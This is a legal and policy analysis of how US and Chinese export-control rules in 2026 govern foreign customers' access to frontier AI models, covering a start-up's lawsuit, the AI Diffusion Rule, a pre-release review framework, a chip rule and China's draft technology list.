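On 23 June 2026 Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Reporters disagreed about whether the company was American or Canadian, but it had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic shut the model down. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reported that it also asked the judge to restore its access while the case went on.

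According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers law. It also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*), and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The classification argument is probably weaker than it seems, because is-informed letters exist to control things that no list covers. The argument that access is not a release bears much more directly on whether hosted access is an export.

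Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion also said each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. The model had been on sale for three days, so it is hard to know how much of this to believe. Still, a small company that had promised clients a product built on Fable 5 could have been in real difficulty.

A week after Legion sued, Commerce withdrew the requirement. The outcome of the case is unclear. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted, and American courts usually dismiss a case as moot once they have nothing left to order. Legion could have replied that Commerce was still free to send another letter, an argument that sometimes persuades a court not to dismiss.

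Anthropic was better placed to test the law in court, but it negotiated instead. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) concludes that cooperating with regulators may bring faster and better results than suing them. This is probably right for a developer, but it means the company with the most money and the best evidence has little reason to get the question answered for its customers.

### Published weights and free speech

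Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published material, so a bank in Paris that downloads an American model's public weights needs no export licence, and neither does a colleague in Singapore who gets them from the bank. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Harvard Law Review suggests that this exclusion might also have protected Fable 5, since Anthropic had made it so widely available. The argument has some merit if letting a person use a model counts as releasing it, because Anthropic would then have released Fable 5 to anyone in the world who signed up, and Commerce would have been trying to control something already published. But the exclusion requires publication without restrictions on further distribution, and customers had no copy to distribute. It would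 be simpler to say that Anthropic had neither published nor released the model. The exclusion could not plausibly cover Mythos 5, which only invited partners could use.

The exclusion reflects the protection of free speech in the First Amendment to the American constitution. Requiring a licence before publication is the kind of restriction American courts distrust most. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether this protection extends to model weights. Researchers publish and study weights, but people don't read them to learn what someone else thinks, and a government lawyer would compare them to a machine part. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the matter unsettled but argues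 that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

All this protects a developer who wants to publish, and it helps foreign users indirectly. It helps the customer of a hosted model much less, because that customer's best free-speech argument is about the model's answers, which look far more like ordinary information than the weights do.

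### What a foreign customer's lawyer can advise

A lawyer advising a company in Paris or Toronto today could say with some confidence that ordinary use of American software over the internet has not needed an export licence, and that three BIS opinions support this. The lawyer could add that a court might well reject a worldwide order like the June letter, and that public weights the company has already downloaded carry much less legal risk than a hosted service.

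Still, the lawyer would be rash to advise the company to rely on winning. Any other provider would probably comply as quickly as Anthropic did, even if the order were doubtful. The customer would lose the service on the first evening, and a court might take months to rule that it should not have. The lawyer also could not say whether BIS still stands by its 2014 opinion for AI models, because the withdrawal of the letter did not settle that question.

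Most of the useful advice is therefore about contracts and preparation. Latham & Watkins recommend planning for a temporary loss of access while a licence application is pending, and adding protections to new cloud contracts. A customer might ask for a refund if a government order interrupts the service, or for help moving its data. It should also expect questions about its staff. HSF Kramer report that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June shutdown to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A company with offices in several countries may one day have to tell its provider which employees are American, and limit the others to a less capable model.

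## What choices make up a licensing regime, and where does unclearness enter?

Anyone designing a licensing regime for AI models has to decide what it controls, which act needs permission and whom it restricts. Other choices are what form permission takes, how officials judge an application, what conditions they attach and how permission ends. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 left several of these points open. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, specified most of them.

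Terms can be unclear in several ways. Some are secret, so the customer cannot read them. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for reviewing new AI models and did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Others are public but vague, and reasonable readers disagree about what they cover. One example is the test behind the June letter, an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. A good lawyer can often use past cases to narrow a vague term, but can do very little with a secret one.

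Other terms are easy to understand but leave the decision to an official. The chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting a senior colleague. A data-centre company in Chile cannot tell from that clause whether Chile will be added.

Finally, a clear term can still change. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended for a year a rule that had automatically extended its trade blacklist to some companies because of who owned them. It scheduled the rule to return on 10 November 2026. An affected company knew the terms and the date, but it could not be sure that BIS would keep to either.

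One reason governments leave terms open is that companies can design products to fall just within a published limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip and the limits on sales to China. Under the Export Control Reform Act, rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also flexible enough to adapt.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. According to the rule, officials wanted to keep the most capable models, and the large clusters of chips that could train them, in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. They also wanted foreign companies to keep using American AI.

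The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement according to the destination. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers. Companies in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with almost no restriction. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced the strictest controls. Most of the world fell in the middle tier, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members, such as Poland and Austria.

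BIS measured chip exports by "total processing performance", a figure for how much computing a chip can do. A middle-tier buyer could receive up to 26.9 million units a year, equivalent to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively approve until the buyer's country had received 790 million units, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. A government could get its country's quota raised to as much as double if it gave Washington security assurances.

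These numbers were public, and BIS promised to publish running totals. But a Polish company planning a data centre could not know how much of the quota other Polish buyers would use before it placed its own order. It also could not know the quota for 2028, when its data centre would still need new chips.

### What to control

BIS controlled closed model weights under entry 4E091 if training used more than 10^26 operations. A compute threshold lets developers work out early whether a model will need a licence, because they set a computing budget before training starts. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and accepted that better measures might emerge.

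The threshold could move, because BIS did not want to control closed models weaker than something anyone could download. It therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it was over the original threshold.

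Working out the higher figure would have been hard, because developers differ in how much performance they get from the same computing power and would also have had to decide which benchmarks counted. They could classify their own models, using official guidance, or ask BIS to do it. A developer that classified its own model wrongly risked breaking the law. Its customers had less to fear from this uncertainty, because better open-weight models could only raise the threshold and free more closed models from control.

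A regime can instead control models that show a dangerous capability in tests. This fits officials' worry more closely, since two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in their ability to break into computers. But nobody can run the final tests until the model exists, and officials must choose the tests, the passing score and whether to test with safeguards on. They may also want to keep the details secret so that developers can't tune a model to pass. Customers then can't tell how close their provider's next model is to being controlled.

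Naming the model, as Lutnick did, is the quickest method and leaves little doubt about which products need a licence today, but it leaves unclear whether the next version will need one. A company could also have started using a controlled model without anyone there deciding to, because many companies' software calls a model through an alias or automatically switches to the newest release. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check model names, aliases and fallback settings for hidden connections to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

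### Which act needs a licence

The Diffusion Rule controlled the movement of weights but added no restrictions on using a model over the internet. BIS reasoned that a thief who copies the weights once can keep the model's full abilities permanently and strip out its safeguards more easily. Hosted use lets the provider keep control of the weights and safeguards, so BIS presented it as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from models whose weights were off limits to them.

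This approach doesn't stop a hosted model from giving a dangerous answer, which was the worry in June 2026. Lutnick's letter required a licence for hosted use too, but its wider scope was unclear. Mayer Brown suggested it could be read broadly, so that any AI service foreigners use remotely could need a licence, as could the work of foreign staff who maintain the systems behind it. It could also be read narrowly, as addressing only these models' offensive cyber abilities. A provider of translation software could therefore need a licence under the broad reading but not under the narrow one.

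Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, raises the question of when an altered model counts as a new one. BIS let anyone train an open-weight model further, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations and sometimes more, without making the result subject to export controls. A bank adapting a model to its own documents would normally use far fewer.

BIS also controlled some weights produced outside the United States. If a French developer trained a closed model above the threshold on chips made with American technology, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a customer in Poland, unless an exception applied. A customer that wanted its own copy of a powerful closed model therefore could not have avoided the rule just by buying from a European company.

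### Whom to restrict, and how to check

Restricting customers by location is the easiest option to apply. A provider can check internet addresses and billing details, although a determined user can disguise both. Restricting customers by ownership makes it harder for a Chinese company to buy through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Diffusion Rule took this approach, based on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. That information is usually public for a listed company, but for a private company with several layers of holding companies, the exporter may have to rely on what the customer tells it.

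Nationality is the hardest to check, which is why Anthropic shut off its two models for everyone in June. An internet address suggests where someone is and a payment card suggests where they bank, but a French student in Boston may have an American address and an American card. The company would have had to collect identity documents, check that they were genuine, and do both again when people's status changed. Among 200 million users, a check that was right 99.9% of the time would still have misjudged 200,000, and each foreigner it let through could have been a violation.

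Business accounts are worse, because the provider deals with a company and usually never meets the people using the account. An American insurer might build a model into its claims software and have some employees who are foreign citizens, while a contractor in Manila handles claims overnight and passes some of the work to another firm. Anthropic would know only the insurer. The insurer might know the contractor's managers, but probably not the subcontractor's staff, and none of these companies is likely to have collected citizenship details for this purpose.

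The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that people can reach a controlled model without logging in directly, because internal tools, automated agents and customer-facing systems can also send it requests. An automated agent has no nationality, so the insurer would have to find out who can give it instructions and who sees its results. A company with thousands of software tools would need more than an evening to follow the firm's advice, which was to trace every direct and indirect connection to the model, work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use it, and keep records of when access was cut off.

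A regime can avoid much of the work by basing access on a person's employer instead of their nationality. The Diffusion Rule exempted deemed exports of controlled weights to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries, so an Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory could have kept working with them. Lutnick's later list of organisations approved for Mythos 5 worked in a similar way. The passage that Axios quoted covers these organisations' "foreign national employees" but does not mention contractors, so a listed hospital that outsources its computer security would still have had to ask its lawyers whether the contractor's foreign staff were covered.

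### How to give permission

An individual licence lets officials examine the particular customer and use, but each application takes time, and the customer depends on the provider to make it. A licence exception is much faster because the provider decides for itself whether the export meets the published conditions. The provider is also responsible for any mistake, so a cautious one may refuse a customer who qualifies. Some countries issue general licences, which are standing permissions for a class of exports and serve much the same purpose.

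Pre-approving customers replaces many decisions with one. The Diffusion Rule expanded an existing "validated end user" programme to do this. A data-centre operator from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply once for approval covering most of the world. A company from elsewhere had to apply separately for each country, and that country's government needed an arrangement with Washington. Pre-approval suits large companies with compliance departments, and a small start-up in Warsaw would probably have had to rent computing from one of them.

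According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would decide a complete application for the worldwide status within 30 days, "as appropriate". BIS could take longer by saying that the application was incomplete or that 30 days was not appropriate in this case. A delay would hold up the applicant and any customers waiting for its data centre.

Officials also need a standard for deciding. They may start from a presumption of approval or of refusal, or judge each application case by case. A presumption gives the customer a rough idea of its chances. Case-by-case review lets officials respond to details that the rule-writers did not foresee, but the customer can learn almost nothing about its chances until there are enough past decisions to compare, and BIS does not normally publish its decisions.

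Even a published standard can be unclear. In its introduction to the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would presume refusal for every application to export controlled weights, then wrote a page later that it would presume approval for the 18 allies. The binding text applied the presumption of refusal only to companies based outside the listed countries. A careful lawyer would have relied on the binding text, and most allied customers could use an exception anyway, so the mistake probably would not have mattered much.

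### Conditions, and how permission ends

Conditions let officials approve a customer they would otherwise refuse. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception for model weights, companies from allied countries had to store the weights in windowless server rooms, at a site with either guards on constant patrol or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. An outside assessor had to certify the computer security every year. These conditions are expensive to meet, but a company can tell whether it has met them.

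The tests for validated end users were less definite. An applicant needed a record of respecting human rights or "a credible plan" to do so. BIS could also consider "any other factor" that showed troubling foreign influence over the company. Such wording helps officials deal with a front company that technically meets every requirement, but it makes honest applicants guess whether they qualify.

Providers may also impose their own conditions on customers. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and acknowledged that this harmed its relations with customers. A bank or a hospital may be unable to agree to that condition, even if export rules allow it to use the model.

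Permission can end on a fixed date, after a breach, or whenever officials choose. BIS licences generally last four years, but the Diffusion Rule cut this to one year for advanced chips. BIS could withdraw a validated end user's status if the company broke the conditions, which it can largely avoid doing, or if either government cancelled the arrangement between the two governments, which is outside the company's control.

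The rule let approved data centres abroad give customers access to AI models over the internet, and it contained an unusual assurance that BIS would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. BIS could still have amended the rule, but the assurance gave foreign customers a published reason to expect the same treatment as customers served from American data centres.

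Fable 5's customers had nothing similar. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model before its release and approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald. If that is right, officials reversed an approval within days. Because the approval was informal, it came with no published terms on when officials could reverse it.

### Open weights and the loophole argument

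The Diffusion Rule did not restrict open-weight models. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies and independent researchers could build on them and study their safety. It also believed that the best closed models were more powerful than the best open-weight ones, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that BIS tried to control AI weights and then exempted most of them. The argument has some merit. A developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights, even though this would make them available to China, which the rule was meant to prevent. A foreign laboratory could also loosen American controls by publishing a strong model, because this would raise the threshold at which closed models need a licence.

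Still, the exemption is defensible. If people in China can download a model, stopping a Polish bank from receiving an equally capable closed one achieves little. And few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train just to avoid applying for a licence.

### What critics said it would do to demand

Governments and companies predicted that the rule would drive customers away. The European Commission objected to limits on some of its members and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that middle-tier customers needed confidence that they could buy more capacity in future, and would look elsewhere without it. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reported that, before BIS published the rule, many in the American technology industry had warned the agency that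 it would harm US companies.

In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would encourage countries to buy "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or build their own technology, according to Jenner & Block. The Trump administration largely agreed. In May BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

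These predictions are weak evidence about unclear terms. Many of the people who made them sold chips or computing, or wanted to buy more, and BIS never enforced the rule, so the predictions were never tested. The main complaint was also about published quotas and unequal treatment. A Polish buyer whose quota is too small has good reason to look for another supplier even if the rule is clear. Smith's point about confidence is more relevant to uncertainty, because it concerns what customers expect to be able to buy later.

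### Eighteen months of a rule that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. One version of its press release described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated". The difference mattered because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one, and Commerce had not done so.

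A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

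In early 2026, the regulations required an American developer to get a licence before sending controlled weights to Poland, but officials had publicly promised not to enforce the requirement. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Most would reasonably have trusted the promise, but a cautious one might have worried that officials would change their minds.

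Companies also had to guess what would replace the Diffusion Rule. In late February 2026 Commerce sent a draft replacement to other departments for review, but it later disappeared from the government's tracking website without explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* reported that, according to an official, the draft had never got beyond an early stage. BIS removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations on 19 November 2026, about 18 months after announcing that it would.

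### A bank in Warsaw

The table shows how the Diffusion Rule and the June letter would apply to a bank in Warsaw that wants to use an American closed-weight model, either over the internet or from a copy on its own servers. It assumes that the model is above the rule's threshold and, for the letter, that it is Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It covers the rule as BIS wrote it and the letter before Lutnick relaxed it.

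| What the bank wants | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To use the hosted model | No new licence requirement | Anthropic needs an individual licence, with no published standard for getting one |
| To hold the weights, with Polish owners | The supplier needs a licence, and BIS presumes refusal | Anthropic needs the same individual licence |
| To hold the weights, with a Dutch parent company | No licence if the storage meets the security conditions | Anthropic needs the same individual licence; the Dutch parent makes no difference |

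Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have presumed that it should refuse a licence to send the Polish-owned bank its own copy of the weights, even though Poland is a NATO ally. A nearby Dutch-owned competitor could have received the same weights under an exception, without an application. If its Dutch parent had then sold it to an Austrian group, it could no longer have received new weights that way. However, both banks could have read these terms before signing a contract, and both could have used the hosted model in the meantime.

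The requirement in the June letter covered every destination as well as every foreign person, so it would have applied even to an American bank's branch in Warsaw. In practice, Anthropic does not give customers its model weights, so the bank could realistically have had only hosted access. It would have lost that access on a Friday night, with no standard to meet and no way to apply on its own behalf.

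## What rules govern foreign access to frontier models at the end of 2026?

By December 2026 the Warsaw bank faced neither of those regimes. Lutnick had withdrawn the June letter and BIS had deleted the Diffusion Rule, so no published American rule singled out frontier models for an export licence. The American government now relies on a voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models before release, and it controls the chips that many foreign providers need. China, which produces many of the alternatives to American models, has published a draft list of AI technologies that would need permission for export.

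### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter. Much of the order is about protecting government computer systems from attackers who use AI and working with private companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The section on how developers release their most capable models is the part that matters to foreign customers.

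Trump gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the Treasury Secretary shares this work with the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks. The NSA's director then decides which models are covered, after consulting several other officials.

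Officials also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer can use it to find out whether a model is covered, even during development. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

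The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start over the trusted partners. Everyone else must also wait through the partners' own head start, which the limit does not cover, so they could wait more than 30 days in total.

A translation agency in Madrid may also have to wait, because the model that translates its contracts may be very good at finding flaws in software. The agency can learn from public documents that officials test for cyber abilities and that the NSA's director makes the decision, but not what level a model has to reach or how close its provider's current model came. A Spanish electricity company might have a better claim to early access, since one aim of the order is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but the order's published terms give it no way to apply.

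The test's questions could show attackers what AI can already do, which is a good reason to keep the test secret. That reason is much weaker for the names of models officials have judged to be covered.

### The framework and the models released since June

Officials finished the AI testing framework in August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has been able to see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

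Who has seen the framework matters for contracts, because a developer that takes part presumably knows what it has agreed to but may not be free to tell its customers. For example, a French insurer could ask its American provider to promise at least a month's warning before any government review delays a model. The provider might be unable to make that promise, or even to explain why.

Some foreign governments want to test a new model before their own hospitals and banks start using it. If the framework stops developers from giving them early access, these governments will have to rely on Washington's judgement or test the model after it goes on sale.

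The clearest example of a staged release is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first gave to a limited group at the government's request. This followed the pattern in Trump's order, but it happened in June, before officials had finished the framework, so OpenAI had no settled terms to follow.

It is unclear whether later models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 went through the same steps. Anthropic had promised in June to give officials early access to some future models, so they may well have reviewed Fable 5.2. But unless the developer or the government explains a release, outsiders can't tell whether officials tested the model and were satisfied, judged that it was not covered, or never saw it. A smooth release therefore gives foreign customers little help in predicting the next one.

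### A voluntary arrangement, or licensing in practice?

Latham & Watkins call Trump's order "light-touch", and its wording supports them. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirements. The exclusion seems deliberate. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both a May draft and the final order explicitly ruled out such a requirement.

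Other lawyers and analysts doubt that developers are free to refuse a review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications" in its subtitle, and Conner writes of a "de facto" licensing system. Their case became stronger in July, when Kessler reminded developers that BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they ignored the voluntary route. Such a restriction could cut a developer off from all its foreign customers in an evening.

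The two readings can be reconciled. Trump's disclaimer limits what officials may do under that section of his order, but it does not reduce the export powers that Congress gave Commerce in 2018. A developer needs no licence to release a model, but if it declines a review, Commerce may decide the next day that it needs one. For developers, "licensing in practice" therefore seems the better description, although the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of one order to Anthropic and one request to OpenAI, both from June, and officials may have behaved differently since they finished the framework.

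Foreign customers might prefer a formal licensing system. Under ordinary export licensing, officials must meet deadlines and give the legal basis for a refusal, and applicants can appeal. The voluntary framework has no published equivalent of any of these rules, so a customer told that no licence is required may still not know how long a decision will take, what a refusal would be based on, or whether it could appeal.

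Under a voluntary framework, a developer may lawfully release a model even if talks with officials fail, whereas a licensing system keeps the model off the market until officials approve it. The administration also wants to sell American AI abroad. Ropes & Gray notes that Trump signed an order to promote AI exports in July 2025. Long delays would work against that policy, so customers have a reason to expect most reviews to be short, but they don't have a commitment they could put in a contract.

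### How the November chip rule reaches other countries' providers

A customer that leaves an American provider may still depend on American permission, because its new provider probably runs on American-designed chips. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 applies to those chips. The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because another of Trump's executive orders replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with that one.

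Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and the computing can reach the company indirectly. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

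Data centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue. If they carry on without one after 17 February 2027, they may face restrictions on future chips.

Suppose a retailer in Jakarta has switched from an American model to a Chinese one, which its developer runs in a rented data centre in Malaysia. The retailer needs no American licence. But the data centre may need one to keep supplying the developer, because the BIS rule covers computing for running advanced models as well as for training them. If BIS refuses the licence, the developer will have to move the work to other chips, perhaps back in China. The retailer might then get slower answers or pay more, even though it has no contract with the data centre.

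The retailer would be in a better position if a Malaysian cloud company ran a Chinese open-weight model for it. The rule depends on who receives the computing, not on who made the model, and the recipient would be the Indonesian retailer. On a plain reading, this part of the rule would not apply.

But the Malaysian cloud company would be affected by another part of the rules. Malaysia is one of five countries (four in South-East Asia, plus Brazil) to which exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if they report to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore expand its Malaysian data centre without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one. A retailer trying to avoid American companies may find that American hosts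 have the easiest access to new chips.

European providers are less exposed. France is not one of the five countries, so location alone doesn't mean a French developer's host needs a licence. The host might need one if it also rented a lot of computing to a Chinese company. The developer can't see its host's other contracts, so it would be sensible to ask for a written assurance. The host will also ask about the developer's ownership, because BIS expects data centres to check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

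All this is much easier to plan for than the unpublished framework, because the five countries, the 90-day deadline and the exemptions are public. It is harder to predict how BIS will decide individual cases and which countries it might act against next. BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export-control system. The rule may also change, because BIS put it into force before taking public comments, which are due by 18 January 2027.

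### China's draft list

China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), issued Announcement No. 48 with the science ministry on 16 October 2026. The announcement imposed an immediate duty to register exports and included a draft that may change.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, computing clusters and agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

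*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, sets out three conditions, and a model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of them: training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranking among the ten most capable models in the world. BIS used the same 10^26 figure in the Diffusion Rule. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten.

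A customer can check a parameter count if the developer publishes it, but a place in the top ten is harder to plan around because it depends on the ranking that officials use and on what competitors release next month. A model could become controlled because it did well in a new test, then stop being controlled when better models overtook it.

The thresholds for agents are less exact than they look. An agent would be restricted if, for example, it could pick the right tool from at least 200 outside tools at least 90% of the time. But the same agent might score 95% on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones, so a seller would need to know which tasks count.

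Under the draft, the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to the ministry spokesman's answers in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Foreigners can use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) without this counting as a technology export. Using a small version that runs on the user's own device doesn't count either, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad does.

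This is close to BIS's approach in the Diffusion Rule and the opposite of Lutnick's in June. It could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The reassurance does not fully cover a Chinese developer that serves foreign customers from a data centre outside China, because it must first move the model's weights there. The spokesman offered an automatic licence, which officials would issue more or less on filing, for relatively low-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. He did not make clear whether a rented data centre in Malaysia would qualify.

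The other gap is that the spokesman mentioned only restricted models when he answered the question about hosted access, and did not address prohibited ones. The prohibited list includes models that offer services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. A foreign customer cannot find out what data a closed model was trained on. Still, this should rarely matter, because few companies are likely to use core data to train a product they want to sell abroad.

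Models whose weights are already public would stay outside the controls. Developers would get an automatic licence for future open releases, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). This would make little difference as long as officials approved every filing. But the licensing step would let them stop a release, so a company that had built its products on one version of an open-weight model could not be sure of getting the next.

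### The duty to register

Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The announcement describes no approval step, so for now this is a filing duty, not an export licence.

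The ministry can also require registration in other situations by giving notice. Like the American "is informed" clause, this lets officials extend the duty without rewriting the published rule. The consequences are much milder, since a company that gets such a notice has to fill in a form, while Anthropic had to withdraw two products.

荣 traces China's concern about foreign ownership to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December of that year, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. Manus's customers might have expected that Chinese authorities would have no power over a Singapore company with an American owner.

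The table shows how the duty and the draft would apply to different ways of using a restricted Chinese model. The obligations fall on the Chinese developer but affect what the customer can get.

| How a foreign customer uses the model | Must the developer register now? | Would it need a licence under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | Probably not | No |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No | No |
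| By downloading weights that the developer publishes later | Unclear | Yes, but an automatic one |
| As a private copy of a closed model on the customer's own servers | Yes | Yes |

The first answer in the middle column is only probable because the spokesman was asked about hosted access after the final catalogue takes effect, not about the period before. His reasoning should apply to both periods, since a customer who sends prompts to a model does not receive the technology behind it. The third answer is unclear because an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, which normally requires registration, but technology already in the public domain is exempt. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they must register, so a cautious developer would probably do so before publishing.

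Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have changed it since or when they will issue a final version. Foreign customers have some reason to wonder how firm the exclusion for hosted access is. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. The October draft is less restrictive for foreign users than those proposals. But the July talks were private, and foreign customers would have had no more warning of their outcome than Anthropic's customers had in June.

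China's draft nonetheless states that using a hosted model from abroad does not count as an export, a question the American government has left open. A customer choosing between the two countries' providers can cite that official statement for China. For the United States, the customer has BIS's old opinions on cloud software and a June letter that pointed the other way.

### What Congress could change

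Congress could replace private letters with a test written into law. The Remote Access Security Act would do this for remote access, although only the House version would reach customers in allied countries. The November rule from BIS already does much of what the bill's sponsors wanted, so Congress has less reason to hurry. The bill also covers access to existing items, not the review of new models before release, so even if it passed, the translation agency in Madrid would still not know how long it might have to wait for the next model.

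## Why would an unclear licence change a buyer's choice of provider?

The translation agency in Madrid could leave its American provider or stay. It could also keep a second provider ready, or put off building anything important on either. Economists have studied each response, mostly in other markets, and several of their theories give the agency a reason to stay.

A buyer's best response depends on whether officials have refused the licence, can withdraw it on published grounds, or keep its terms secret or vague. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access, had reason to fear losing it again, and could not read the licence terms. A customer that then switched providers could have been reacting to any of these three problems.

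### Delaying a costly commitment

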